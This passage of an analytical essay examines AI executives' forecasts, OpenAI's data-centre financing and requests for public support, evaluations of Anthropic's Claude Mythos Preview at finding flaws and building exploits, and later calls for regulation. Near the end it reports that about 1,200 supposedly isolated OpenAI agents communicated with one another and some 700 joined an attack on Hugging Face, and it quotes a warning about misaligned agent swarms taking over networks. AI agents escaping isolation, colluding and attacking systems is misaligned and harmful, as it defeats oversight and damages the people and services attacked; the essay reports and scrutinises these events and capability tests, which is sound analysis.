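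His latest forecast is easier to check. International Business Times UK reported that on 10 November 2026 he admitted that xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. That gives him until about 10 February 2027. The admission is more believable than the prediction, because it could only hurt SpaceX, the listed company that now owns xAI.

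Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is a useful comparison because Google can fund his work from advertising. In March 2025, a week after Amodei's talk, he expected AGI in five to ten years, or 2030 at the earliest. His definition was stricter than Anthropic's because it required all the cognitive abilities that people have. Even so, the gap of several years is roughly what one would expect if the need to raise money had shortened Amodei's forecast.

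By October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His earliest date had moved from 2030 to late 2028. Google had no new need for investors that would explain the change, so his revision is better evidence of unexpectedly fast progress in AI than another confident forecast from Anthropic would be.

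## OpenAI's computing plans and its requests for federal support

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump appeared at the White House with Sam Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle to announce Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". OpenAI forecast that the project would create hundreds of thousands of American jobs. Trump promised over 100,000 "almost immediately", according to Just Security.

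Stargate was to be privately funded, and Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) says the White House only hosted the announcement. Within two months, OpenAI was asking the federal government for more support.

### From capability to computing to public money

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas that Anthropic had answered a week earlier. Lehane (2025) wrote that American AI was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. He also gave three rules that connect capability to computing.

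The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each further step in intelligence therefore multiplies the cost by the same factor. If that factor is ten and one step costs $1 billion, the next costs $10 billion and the third $100 billion. Anyone who accepts this rule and forecasts steady gains in capability is also forecasting exponential growth in spending.

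Such spending pays off only if the value of intelligence grows at least as fast as its cost. Lehane wrote that OpenAI believes this value is "super-exponential", which would be enough. He gave no evidence for this belief, which investors and taxpayers would be relying on mainly.

His second rule is that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and his third is that AI takes less and less time to beat people at new tests. Falling prices could mean that the country needs fewer data centres. Lehane answered that lower prices lead to much more use, so the forecast of computing needs also depends on how many new uses customers find.

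To pay for data centres, he supported "government offtake and guarantees" (an offtake agreement is a promise to buy), tax credits, loans and a sovereign wealth fund. He said the administration had already proposed such measures. He also asked for faster permits and new transmission lines, and made two requests that have little to do with computing: freedom to train on copyrighted works and relief from state AI laws.

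### The October letter

By October, OpenAI was presenting electricity as the main obstacle. In a letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Lehane asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. The comparison is a little misleading because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated output. China would still be well ahead on any measure.

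Lehane also wanted Congress to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a 35% tax credit for chip factories, to cover AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. If the credit had applied to all of Stargate's $500 billion, it would have been worth $175 billion. He requested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of goods such as transformers and copper.

Lehane supported these requests with an internal OpenAI estimate that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP growth over three years. Five percent of the American economy's yearly output of about $30 trillion is $1.5 trillion. If Lehane meant the total extra output over the three years, each dollar invested would have to generate $1.50, which is plausible when many workers are idle. He may instead have meant that the economy would end up 5% larger, in which case investing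 about $333 billion a year would have to raise yearly output by $1.5 trillion, or four and a half times the yearly investment.

Skilled construction workers already had work, however. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI's own plans would need about 20% of the existing workforce in trades such as specialised electricians. Unless the country trained many more, OpenAI would have to draw these workers from other projects. An estimate of the growth from AI should subtract what those projects would have produced.

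### The backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow the financing of chips for data centres. When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Altman (Warren (2026)).

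In a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders charge less interest. On $100 billion of loans, a rate two percentage points lower would save the borrower $2 billion a year. The guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if the borrower repays. If the borrower defaults and lenders recover only half their money from the borrower, taxpayers lose $50 billion.

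Friar withdrew the remark that evening, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout. Hours later, Altman posted that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (Tom's Hardware).

That is hard to reconcile with the March submission, in which Lehane had supported guarantees and loans to help pay for data centres. It fits better with the October letter, where the guarantees were for manufacturers, although the tax credit would have helped data centres directly. Warren pointed out that Altman had not rejected guarantees for the AI industry as a whole, which would also benefit OpenAI. But she had overstated her case in an earlier letter to the White House, published by the Senate Banking Committee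 (2025), when she wrote that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centres. Lehane had suggested using that law for industrial supplies.

### What the government granted

Trump administration officials told Bloomberg that the administration had ruled out the backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Only Congress could expand the tax credit.

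The federal government helped mostly by changing rules. In his October letter, Lehane thanked the administration for several of these changes, including a faster way to approve software for government use, which he had requested in March. The Energy Department had also asked the federal electricity regulator to set standard rules for connecting very large users to the grid.

Effingham County in Georgia gave OpenAI a direct subsidy by halving its property tax for 15 years on a planned $20 billion data centre, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI said it would pay all of the project's power costs, in line with a state rule that stops utilities from passing such costs on to other customers.

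Nvidia, a private company, provided something close to Friar's backstop. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to a guarantee for the first 4.25 gigawatts of OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio. This weakens the argument that only the government could take on the risk. But Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so if OpenAI got into trouble, Nvidia could lose a large customer and have to pay that customer's debts at the same time.

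### From gigawatts to revenue

Lehane put the Stargate commitment at 10 gigawatts for $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The research group Epoch AI gives a lower cost, about $38 billion per gigawatt, for each of two sites. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts at Stargate's first site, in Texas, and its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects $53 billion for 1,400 megawatts nearby. The two ratios are so close that Epoch AI probably used the same cost formula for both sites, so they should count as one estimate.

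To turn a building cost into a yearly bill, suppose investors want a return r and the equipment lasts n years. An investment of K then has to earn

yearly payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

This estimate assumes that $35 billion of the $50 billion buys chips that last five years, the other $15 billion buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty, and investors want a 10% return. The chips then cost $9.2 billion a year, and the buildings and power equipment cost $1.8 billion. Electricity at six cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $0.5 billion, and upkeep perhaps another $0.5 billion, for a total of $12 billion a year.

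OpenAI's revenue also has to cover expenses other than computing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes an investor presentation in which the company planned to spend $856 billion on computing from 2026 to 2030 and $262 billion on everything else. At that ratio, each gigawatt has to bring in another $3.7 billion a year, for a total of $15.7 billion. The table shows how much the result for 10 gigawatts depends on the assumptions.

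| Assumption | Revenue needed each year for 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|
| As above | $157 billion |
| Chips last three years instead of five | $205 billion |
| Building costs $38 billion per gigawatt | $130 billion |
| A 35% tax credit covers the whole investment | $118 billion |
| A government guarantee lets investors accept 5% | $140 billion |

The tax credit would therefore have been worth more to OpenAI than the guarantee, although it caused much less of an uproar.

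At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, which would support about three gigawatts on the first set of assumptions. The $350 billion it forecast for 2030 would support 22 gigawatts, so OpenAI could afford its plans if that forecast is right. To meet it, revenue would have to grow by 77% a year from the $36 billion the company forecast for 2026. At 41% a year, the growth rate of recently listed companies in the study of SPAC mergers, revenue would reach only $142 billion by 2030.

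### The totals and the buildings

OpenAI has given several totals for its computing plans, and they measure different things. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares the totals the company gave investors in February and July 2026. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gives another figure from July. The yearly averages below assume that all three totals cover 2026 to 2030.

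| Date | Total | What it covers | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Stargate investment over four years | $125 billion |
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments over eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | Planned computing spending to 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026, press reports | $750 billion | Planned computing spending to 2030 | $150 billion |
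| July 2026, investor presentation | $856 billion | Planned computing spending to 2030 | $171 billion |

The total for OpenAI's computing plans fell by more than half, from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, but the yearly average fell by only about a third and was nearly back to its earlier level by July.

OpenAI's revenue forecasts also rose. Warren's letter cites earlier projections of $30 billion for 2026 and $200 billion for 2030, both lower than those in the July presentation. Sales then stalled, and the $50 billion in November was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal's sources largely blamed a lacklustre launch of the GPT-6.2 model. Two months of flat sales do not refute a forecast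 for 2030, but OpenAI had by then signed computing commitments of around $750 billion.

Construction has also been slower than planned. In October 2025 Lehane wrote that OpenAI would secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of that year, "ahead of schedule", but he was counting agreements, while the original announcement referred to money invested.

Epoch AI uses satellite images of cooling equipment, permits and company statements to estimate how much computing capacity actually exists. In April 2026 it lowered its estimate for the Abilene site after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts of computing were running, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana, begun at around the same time as the Abilene site, passed one gigawatt in March,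 five times Stargate's capacity.

By November, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 824 megawatts of computing capacity, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling and other equipment if the ratio it used in April still holds. The total matches the original plan for the site and suggests that the builders caught up faster than Palladium expected in July, when it wrote that full power might not come until mid-2027. But OpenAI and Oracle had abandoned an expansion that would have added nearly another gigawatt.

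Nearly half of Stargate's four years had passed by then, and the estimated cost of Abilene was about 6% of the promised $500 billion. Total spending must be higher, because six other American sites were under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projected in April that the seven sites together would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, close to the capacity originally promised. The Week's *Data centers* cites a gloomier estimate from Goldman Sachs for the industry as a whole, that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. It also reports that Oracle has taken legal steps to protect itself against the delay or cancellation of its project in New Mexico, another Stargate site, after regulators blocked a gas pipeline.

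### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman set goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He announced them in the same livestream as the $1.4 trillion computing plan, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

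Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself, and that most of its evidence was about spending. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure rises even when an agent spends all night on a dead end.

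OpenAI's figures on finished tasks are more useful. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns also need help, so this fits the definition. The company also admitted that agents did very little high-level planning, and that research as a whole was probably not speeding up as much as these measures were.

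The claim is probably true by OpenAI's modest definition. Claude's translation of half a million lines of code in 11 days was a longer piece of supervised work, though it was engineering, not research. But the public has only OpenAI's word for the success rates, and the company was in talks with investors that month. For the 2028 goal, OpenAI could publish the definition and a set of tasks in advance and let an outside evaluator grade the results.

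### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Altman's forecasts, like Amodei's, can help bring about what they predict by attracting money for computing. They can also speed up construction, because utilities plan power stations for the data centres they expect, and officials may hurry the permits for a project they consider vital to the country. Lehane was counting on this effect in March 2025, when he wrote that government purchases would "signal to markets that the demand will be there".

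This weakens a success as evidence of foresight, by an amount that depends on how much the help matters. Suppose that, without the help, an expert would be right about a goal like this 60% of the time and a guesser 20%. A success is then three times as likely from the expert. If the money that the forecast attracts raises those chances to 80% and 60%, a success is only 1.3 times as likely from the expert. A failure is twice as likely from the guesser in both cases, so it counts against the forecaster as much with the money as without it.

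The process also runs in reverse. Palladium attributes the cancelled expansion at Abilene to a change in OpenAI's own cash-flow forecasts. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI shrank to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). When the Journal reported the weak sales in December 2026, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell by as much as 10% (The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*). If investors withdraw and OpenAI then misses its 2028 goal, its defenders could say that the forecast was right about the technology and wrong only about the money. Altman could prevent that argument by stating now how much computing the goal requires.

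Revenue forecasts are easier to score, because investors can pay for a data centre but customers still have to want what it produces.

### Should the public pay?

The national security argument for public support is that American companies will lose to China if they cannot get enough power and chips. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) doubts that an American lead would last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His argument applies more to OpenAI's request for relief from state laws than to its requests for power, because he is arguing against giving up safety rules to win the race, and because data centres are harder to copy than models.

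There is a case for grid investment that does not depend on AI. A transmission line serves many users, and no single company will pay for benefits that go to others. Lehane cited a Midwestern line that took 13 years to complete. If OpenAI's forecasts are wrong, other customers can use the power, but OpenAI's chips will be nearly worthless after a few years. The public therefore takes a much bigger risk on those forecasts by subsidising data centres than by investing in the grid.

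Palladium argues more broadly for public financial institutions that would let ordinary investors fund computing, much as they fund mortgages. It argues that the whole effort now depends on a few companies' cash. But mortgages are an awkward precedent, because in 2008 the US government had to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies it had created.

Warren objects that shareholders would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. She does not oppose tax credits or loan guarantees in general, and asked the White House how taxpayers would share in the benefits. The government could, for example, take shares in any company whose loans it guarantees, but Lehane proposed nothing like this in either document. A tax credit would also reward Google and Meta for data centres that they can afford to build anyway.

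Households can also end up subsidising data centres through their electricity bills if a utility builds for a project that is later cancelled. In November 2026 OpenAI promised to pay for the power and grid upgrades its sites need and to provide financial guarantees against cancellation, according to VietnamPlus' *OpenAI huy động được 11 tỷ USD*. The promise covers only future sites that OpenAI owns and operates, whereas at Abilene Oracle owns the chips.

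## Claude Mythos Preview, a warning that outsiders could test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at breaking into computers that the company would not sell it to the general public. This claim was mainly about what the model could already do, and outsiders tested it within weeks.

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company also wrote that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It forecast that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people who would use them carelessly or maliciously.

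Dario Amodei gave this forecast a timeframe in May, at an Anthropic event for the financial industry. He estimated that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind Anthropic's and that companies had about that long to repair their software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. By that estimate, Chinese developers would catch up between November 2026 and May 2027.

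Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

Anthropic's policy request was vaguer. The company wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology" and that governments should help to assess the risks. A lead gives defenders more time, but it also benefits American labs, and software flaws need fixing whichever country is ahead.

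Anthropic announced its $65 billion funding round in May, less than eight weeks after the warning. Warning that a model is dangerous also suggests that it is capable, which could have helped Anthropic sell shares. Critics who suspected a publicity stunt pointed to OpenAI's handling of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei worked there. OpenAI held back the full version for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

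The timing is weak evidence for this suspicion. Anthropic's sales had grown even faster than its valuation since February, so investors had reason to pay more even without Mythos. Holding the model back also cost the company some sales, although a short restriction on a widely discussed product may earn that money back.

### Evidence that the ability was real

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier ones. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that governments wanted independent verification and that AISI had early access to the model.

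The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from looking around to taking full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

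Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, since three successes are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But later tests produced more successes. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10.

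These networks were easier targets than most real ones. AISI gave the model access to them at the start, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Outsiders could check only a few of the thousands of vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explained that more than 99% of them were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic gave details of some that had been fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. For some of the others, it published hashes of its documents about them.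 These digital fingerprints will let outsiders confirm later that Anthropic had the documents in April.

Anthropic also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if this rate held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. That is a bold extrapolation, because Anthropic sent contractors the flaws that looked most serious rather than a random sample.

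The most useful independent review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as an elite security researcher. Amazon praised it too, though Amazon owns part of Anthropic. But in curl, a widely used and heavily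 checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

### The attack on HAWK

Further evidence came from mathematics. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST, and had survived two years of expert review.

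On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented an attack by Mythos Preview that in effect halved the length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of breaking a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one at risk.

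Anthropic published the method and code that carries it out. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and it thanked them for helping to verify it. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication. They knew HAWK better than anyone and had a strong reason to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is much better evidence than praise from a partner.

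Some results are harder to check. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which took it a week. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the improvement was correct.

### Cheaper models and competitors

The best-known sceptical test came from a competitor, AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

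But Fort had already picked out the faulty piece of code, while Mythos Preview had to find it in a whole program. The forum essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models also got hints about what to look for. A reader then suggested trying the repaired FreeBSD code, so Fort ran six of the models on it three times each. Three of them reported a flaw every time, as they had with the faulty code, so their reports on this test were no evidence of a flaw. Only one model was right in every run.

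Fort published these results himself and argues that a well-designed system around a cheap model can filter out false alarms. AISLE's record supports him better than the experiment does. Its system started in mid-2025 and by April had used models from several companies to find more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication with similar results, but neither replication showed a small model building the kind of complex exploit that Mythos Preview built.

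Mythos Preview was therefore not the only model that could find flaws. Anthropic had partly admitted this in April, when Carlini and colleagues advised defenders to start with models already on sale, which they called "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities".

Mythos Preview had only a short lead in building exploits. In April, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. Sam Altman said that OpenAI was finding "similar results" with its own model, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). AISI's tests soon partly supported his claim, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend, which puts it four or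 five months behind the version that Anthropic's partners received.

### How far the ability has spread

Anthropic itself made such models more widely available. In April it had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to sell similar models once it had better safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* reported that on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. Just Security reports that at least one group gained access to Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

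Open-weight models would be a more dangerous route, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The strongest, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, both of which Anthropic had released before Mythos Preview.

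OODAloop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reported in June that Chinese AI matched Mythos in some scenarios. Security researchers were talking about finding bugs, where Mythos's lead was smallest, so AISI's result does not contradict them. It does show that in July, models that anyone can download still lacked Mythos's full ability.

If the lag of four to seven months had held, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. Amodei's forecast has until May 2027 to come true.

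Attacks have increased. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that there were more in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw attackers using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that the methods were not new, but that AI had made them faster and cheaper. We would expect this if AI hacking tools in general had spread, so it is weak evidence that criminals have anything like Mythos.

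### Washington and London

Governments took many steps on AI and computer security in the months after April, but only some have a documented connection to Mythos.

| Government action in 2026 | Connection to Mythos |
|---|---|
| AISI's tests, April and May | Documented: AISI tested the model and published the results |
| US order of 2 June asking labs for up to 30 days of early access | Mostly inferred from timing |
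| US order in June to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption | Inferred from timing; officials had worried about quantum computers for years |
| Warning on 22 June by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries | Partly documented: AISI wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings |
| US restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer | Documented: officials were concerned about these models |
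| British measures in October against AI risks | Inferred from timing |

In late June the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and export controls forced Anthropic to disable both for a time. The risk of such a response makes the April warning more believable. Anthropic may not have foreseen this particular rule, but it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and had little reason to expect leniency.

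The restrictions also count against the view that the warning was an attempt at regulatory capture, since Anthropic was the first company they hurt. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the think tank Stimson Center, makes the more careful criticism that controls on access could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. That could happen whatever Anthropic intended. Project Glasswing had a mild form of this problem from the start, because large companies got the tool first and most small ones had to wait.

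### A finding that the public cannot check

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA and two other agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. Eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the request, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

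On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic explained their part, saying that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They promised to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

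Withholding the method is reasonable if the weakness is real, but a company that had found little could give the same reason for withholding it. Anthropic had listed its shares only weeks earlier, and a model that can find weaknesses in the internet's encryption would impress investors.

A statement from Britain's NCSC made the second explanation much less likely. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters on 3 December that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which employs mathematicians who can judge such work. It would lose a lot of credibility by vouching for an error, and it gains nothing when an American company's shares rise, so Whitehouse would have been very unlikely to say this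 if the finding were empty.

It has that ratio only for the claim that a real weakness exists. The public still does not know which algorithms have it, how much an attack would cost or how much of the work the AI did. Outsiders can answer such questions when research is published. On 30 November Anthropic had released four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reported outside cryptographers' calculation that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the new attack needs to break those standards. Within days, the public knew that the result was important but harmless for now. For the withheld finding, people have to take governments' word that it is harmless for now.

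*The Record* reported that the United States had briefed the NCSC, so the American and British judgements may rest on the same analysis and should not be counted as separate confirmations. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, called the matter "a big deal", but he too had been relying on a briefing, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Two rival labs found weaknesses separately, which is better support if they found the same ones.

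The responses of the people with access are also informative. The NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). If that report is right, officials took the finding very seriously. The NCSC, however, kept its deadlines of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest, and Whitehouse called them sufficient. He may think the danger is distant, or doubt that large organisations can move faster.

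Outsiders will be able to check part of the companies' promise, because anyone who connects to a website can see which encryption it uses. The companies could also offer better proof without revealing the method. If the attack already works on small keys, cryptographers could give the companies some to break. If it doesn't, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish a hash of their results, as Anthropic did in April for the software flaws it had found, so that people can later confirm what the labs knew in December 2026.

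## Anthropic's call to slow AI development before its stock market listing

For six months before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their cryptography findings in December 2026, Dario Amodei had been asking for laws that would restrict companies like his own. During that time, Anthropic also prepared and completed the largest stock market listing on record, so critics asked whether his warnings were meant to sell shares or hold back competitors.

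| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially files a draft prospectus |
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes *When AI Builds Itself*, a post on recursive self-improvement |
| June | Amodei asks for a government power to block AI models in *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the labs to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 5 November | METR reports that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
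| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes five principles for a law and announces a delay in training Anthropic's next model |

### From mandatory tests to a speed limit

In June, Amodei forecast in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the computing power used to train it, held for "only a year or two longer". That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Anthropic had said on its website that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, so the company was now giving a later date, just after filing to sell shares.

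He argued that the government should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft, and asked for five things:

- Mandatory testing of models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
- A government power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, with protection against political favouritism.
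- Testing by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects.
- Strong security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Prompt reports of safety incidents.

The power to block went further than OpenAI's plan of 2 June, which would have let officials test a model but not block it. Amodei's essay also covered wage insurance, faster drug approvals, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, limits on government purchases of personal data, and tighter export controls on chips.

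In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August had found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

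Amodei asked readers to imagine a swarm of agents that was more capable but just as misaligned (as far from doing what its developers intended). He wrote that in 6–12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the ..." (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

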